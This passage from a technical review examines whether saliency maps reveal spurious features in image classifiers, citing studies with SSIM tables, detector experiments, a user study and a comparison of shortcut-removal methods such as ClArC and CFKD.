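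The maps were compared by structural similarity (SSIM), with scores of 0.2 to 0.4 treated as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The "ideal map" in the table marks only the planted signal.

| Comparison | Tag, bone age: gradient | Tag, bone age: guided backpropagation | Tag, dogs: gradient | Tag, dogs: guided backpropagation | Blur, bone age: gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
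| Spurious network and ideal map | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| Normal network and ideal map | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.81 | – |
| Spurious and normal network, signal in view | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Spurious and normal network, signal absent | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.28 |

SmoothGrad and integrated gradients gave results close to those of the plain gradient for the tag. The experiment did not include Grad-CAM or learned masks.

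The first row shows that the maps mark a visible tag fairly well when the network relies on it. The last row represents a user who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this user. Their figures support this for guided backpropagation, whose maps look alike for the two networks. For the plain gradient, a similarity of 0.37 is weak by their scale, so the maps did differ. But this difference is little help to the user, who has only one network and no normal one to compare it with. The maps of two normal networks trained from different random starts might also differ as much.

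Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that such similarity scores are hard to interpret. They built artificial heatmaps for a network that relies on a stripe. In the first comparison in their table, perfect maps scored 1.000 and maps of pure noise scored 0.965. But Adebayo and colleagues had found that two random images have a similarity close to zero. The discrepancy may come from the small constant in the SSIM formula, which dominates when a map's values vary very little and makes any two such maps seem alike.

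Cardozo and colleagues replace the score with a direct test of whether the maps contain information about the shortcut, as researchers often call a spurious feature that a network relies on:

1. Train 100 networks on images with a planted artefact in one class, and 100 on clean images.
2. Compute heatmaps with integrated gradients for 70 networks of each kind.
3. Train a separate classifier, the detector, to tell from a single heatmap which kind of network produced it.
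4. Test the detector on heatmaps from the remaining 60 networks. Guessing would be right half the time.

The experiments used two collections of computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The hardest images for the detector should be those that lack the artefact and belong to a class that never had it.

| Artefact | dSprites, all images | dSprites, hardest images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, hardest images |
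| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Square in the corner | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise over the whole image | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

A classifier's reliance on a shortcut leaves traces in heatmaps even when the shortcut is out of view. But according to Cardozo and colleagues, people looking at the hardest 3dshapes heatmaps would find no obvious sign of this reliance.

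This result does not contradict the one for human users, and it is weaker than the paper's subtitle suggests. The subtitle refers to unknown spurious correlations, but the artefact was unknown only in the sense that it was absent from some images. The detector had learned from 70 networks with exactly that artefact, and an auditor who could train those networks would already know what to look for. The test would be more relevant to practice if the detector had to recognise networks with an artefact that was absent from its training set.

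### Features with no location

The blurred background was much harder to find than the tag, even for a user who knew about it. On bone age, the plain gradient's similarity to the ideal map fell from 0.65 for the tag to 0.21 for the blur, and that of guided backpropagation fell from 0.81 to 0.13. (An appendix table gives 0.70 and 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison for blur, so the exact figures are uncertain.)

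*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) lists other properties that heatmaps can miss, including an object's size, its position and the image's colour profile. A network whose score is the average brightness of the image shows the problem. With N pixels, the derivative with respect to each pixel is 1/N, so the gradient map is uniform. The map is accurate, but a reader who expects a highlighted region will learn nothing from it.

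If a classifier relies on an image's average brightness, a deletion mask that blurs the image will not reveal it. Blurring a region leaves the average almost unchanged, so the class score does not fall, wherever the search puts the mask. A black fill would lower the score in proportion to the light it removed, and the search would settle on the brightest part of the photograph. If that part were the sky, a reader might wrongly conclude that the network recognises sky. The practical test for such features is to brighten, recolour or resize the whole image and record the class score.

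### False alarms

In their experiment, Adebayo and colleagues count a map as a false alarm if it marks the planted signal although the network ignores it. On hand X-rays with the tag, the normal network's gradient map had a similarity of 0.56 to the ideal map, compared with 0.65 for the spurious network. On dog images, the normal network scored higher, at 0.76 against 0.71. By this measure, a user could not tell from the gradient map which network relied on the tag.

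Some of these false alarms may come from how similarity is measured. The ideal map is blank except for the tag, so any map with large dark areas will resemble it to some extent, whether or not it marks the tag. The false alarms for guided backpropagation are probably real, because the method tends to mark strong edges whatever the network has learned, and a printed tag has strong edges. Blank areas have less effect on the pasted-object test by Li and colleagues, which produced far fewer false alarms, especially for the plain gradient. Covering the tag can settle a doubtful case, since this should hardly change a normal network's logit.

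### What users made of the maps

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to judge a classifier of dog breeds. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told some of them about possible spurious signals. One group saw SmoothGrad maps, another saw the training images that had most influenced each prediction, and a third saw scores from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. A control group saw only the predictions.

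| Median rating | Normal network, not told | Spurious network, not told | Normal network, told | Spurious network, told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method led uninformed participants to reject the spurious network, and that only TCAV led informed participants to reject it. This is correct if rejection means a rating below 3, but it leaves out a modest success. Without any warning, participants who saw SmoothGrad maps rated the spurious network one point lower than the normal one, while those who saw only predictions rated the two the same. The maps made people hesitate, which might have been enough to prompt a closer look in a real project.

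Maps can also push an undecided user towards approving the network. The Oregon State University team behind I-GOS reports in *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* that, in many of its studies, simple heatmaps raised people's trust without helping them predict the network's output, and sometimes made their predictions worse.

### One sufficient region among several

Even a mask that passes every check can mislead when an image contains more than one sufficient region, because the mask shows only one of them. In one photograph, Shitole and colleagues found three different parts of a goldfinch that were each enough for VGG to recognise the species with high confidence. They argue that such a decision is best written as a list of alternatives, for example "head and wing, or wing and tail".

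How often researchers find this depends partly on how widely they search. Shitole and colleagues found only one separate region in most of the ImageNet images they examined, but the share with at least two rose from 11% with their most restricted search to 18% with their widest.

When several regions are each enough for a network to recognise an object, a search that favours small masks will select the smallest. Suppose a network can recognise a horse either by the animal, which takes up 20% of the image, or by a watermark, which takes up 2%. The smallest preservation mask will show the watermark. This reveals a real weakness, since the watermark alone produces the label. But a reader would also conclude that the network needs the watermark, although it would label the horse correctly without it.

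The same preference for small masks can hide a large spurious feature. If the network can recognise a polar bear either from the bear, at 15% of the image, or from the snow, at 40%, the smallest mask shows the bear and the network looks sound. Penalties on mask size therefore make compact features such as tags easier to discover and backgrounds harder to discover. A second search that penalises overlap with the first mask, as Byra and Skibbe's method does, could find the snow.

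### Pixels that mean nothing to people

A region can be sufficient for a confident prediction even if it contains nothing a person can recognise. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) introduces Batched Gradient SIS, which searches for small sets of pixels that are sufficient in this sense. On CIFAR-10, networks stayed confident with 95% of each 32-by-32-pixel image hidden, although people could not make out any meaningful feature in the remaining 51 or so pixels. On ImageNet, pixels near the border of the image were enough.

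The paper argues that the patterns found by the search are real regularities of the benchmark rather than adversarial examples. It points out that the remaining pixels keep their original values and that the patterns also suffice for high accuracy on test images. On this account, the network has learned regularities that have little to do with the objects. The paper calls this "overinterpretation".

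This answer is only partly satisfying. There are so many possible sets of 51 pixels that a search may find one that happens to trigger the network, even if similar patterns don't affect its predictions on full images. Training a new network on the selected pixels shows that they carry information about the label, but some of that information could lie in their positions, as Jethani and colleagues demonstrated for masks. The result does show that the network can make confident predictions without the objects, so it is likely to make errors on images in which these patterns are missing or belong to other classes.

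Extremal perturbations and most other learned masks could not have found these pixel sets, because their smoothness requirements rule out scattered pixels. This makes the masks easier to read, but the search will return a face or a wheel even when a few dozen scattered pixels would have been enough for the classifier. According to the paper, averaging the predictions of several networks and randomly dropping input pixels during training can both reduce the problem.

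### Networks that behave alike

If several regions can support the same answer, two networks may give the same answers for different reasons. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) tested this on ratings instead of labels, training networks to predict how authentic people would find 1,367 AI-generated images. They froze the weights of six pretrained networks and trained a small set of new layers on top of each, ten times per network. They then computed maps with Grad-CAM, LIME and a method that masks pixels at several scales.

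Several of the networks predicted the authenticity ratings about equally well, reaching roughly 80% of the maximum accuracy possible given the disagreement among human raters. Yet their maps mostly agreed only weakly with one another. The two VGG networks mainly predicted image quality, which tends to go along with authenticity. Image quality therefore acted much like a spurious feature, and the researchers found this by statistically separating the quality ratings from the authenticity ratings, not by looking at the maps.

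Maps from the same pretrained network were usually stable across the ten training runs, but the runs shared all the fixed layers and differed only in the small part on top and in the data split, which makes this stability less reassuring. Weak agreement between different networks does not show that the maps are wrong, because the networks may rely on different cues, or each map may show a different part of the same redundant evidence.

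Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude that a map from a network that predicts human judgements is weak evidence about the cues people use. A similar caution applies to audits of classifiers. The convolutional network and the Fisher vector classifier were almost equally good at finding horses, but only one of them used the watermark. A clean map for one network is therefore weak evidence about another, even if their accuracy is similar.

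### Removing the shortcut

Once someone has identified a spurious feature, they still have to correct the network. In an April 2026 study, Delzer and Bender compared five methods for doing this under difficult conditions: few images, a very strong link between the spurious feature and the label, and the same link in the validation data used to choose settings. Two of the five methods do not use explanations. Group DRO gives more weight to rare groups, such as blond men, and deep feature reweighting retrains the last layer on a balanced set of images.

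Two others, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, work on the network's internal activations. They first estimate the direction v in which activations move when the spurious feature is present. P-ClArC then replaces the component of every activation a along that direction with the average for images without the feature, z:

a′ = a − v(vᵀa) + v(vᵀz)

For example, if v = (1, 0), a = (5, 2) and z = (1, 3), the result is (1, 2). The correction replaces the first number, which carried the spurious feature, with its value from the clean images and leaves the second unchanged. If a genuine feature also affects the first number, the correction removes part of that feature too. RR-ClArC instead retrains the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to v.

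The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), generates new training images:

1. A generative model makes a small, realistic change to a photograph until the classifier changes its label.
2. A "teacher", who can be a human expert or a second network without the bias, decides whether the object or property that the label names has really changed.
3. If it has not, the new image joins the training data with its original label.
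4. The classifier trains on the enlarged set, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose a network detects smiles partly by how bold a watermark is. CFKD's generator may turn "not smiling" into "smiling" by darkening the watermark without changing the mouth. The teacher sees that the person is still not smiling, and the image becomes a counterexample to the shortcut. Because the generator can add a feature, recolour an image or resize an object, CFKD can in principle deal with absent and unlocalised features that heatmaps fail to show. Bender and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer CFKD, though it requires a generator that can produce the relevant change.

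Delzer and Bender found that the explanation-based methods generally did better than the other two, and that CFKD improved the networks most consistently. Bender also led the 2025 paper on CFKD, and Delzer co-authored it, so confirmation by another group would be valuable. The result also provides little support for heatmaps, since CFKD uses edited images and a teacher's judgement.

All the methods in the comparison except CFKD require labels showing which images contain the spurious feature. Delzer and Bender tested these methods both with the true labels and with labels from SpRAy, a heatmap-based method. SpRAy performed poorly when the features were complex or the rare groups very small. Researchers also need the rare groups to choose a method's settings, which is difficult with few examples. If the validation data include only four blond men, one changed prediction moves that group's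 accuracy by 25 percentage points.
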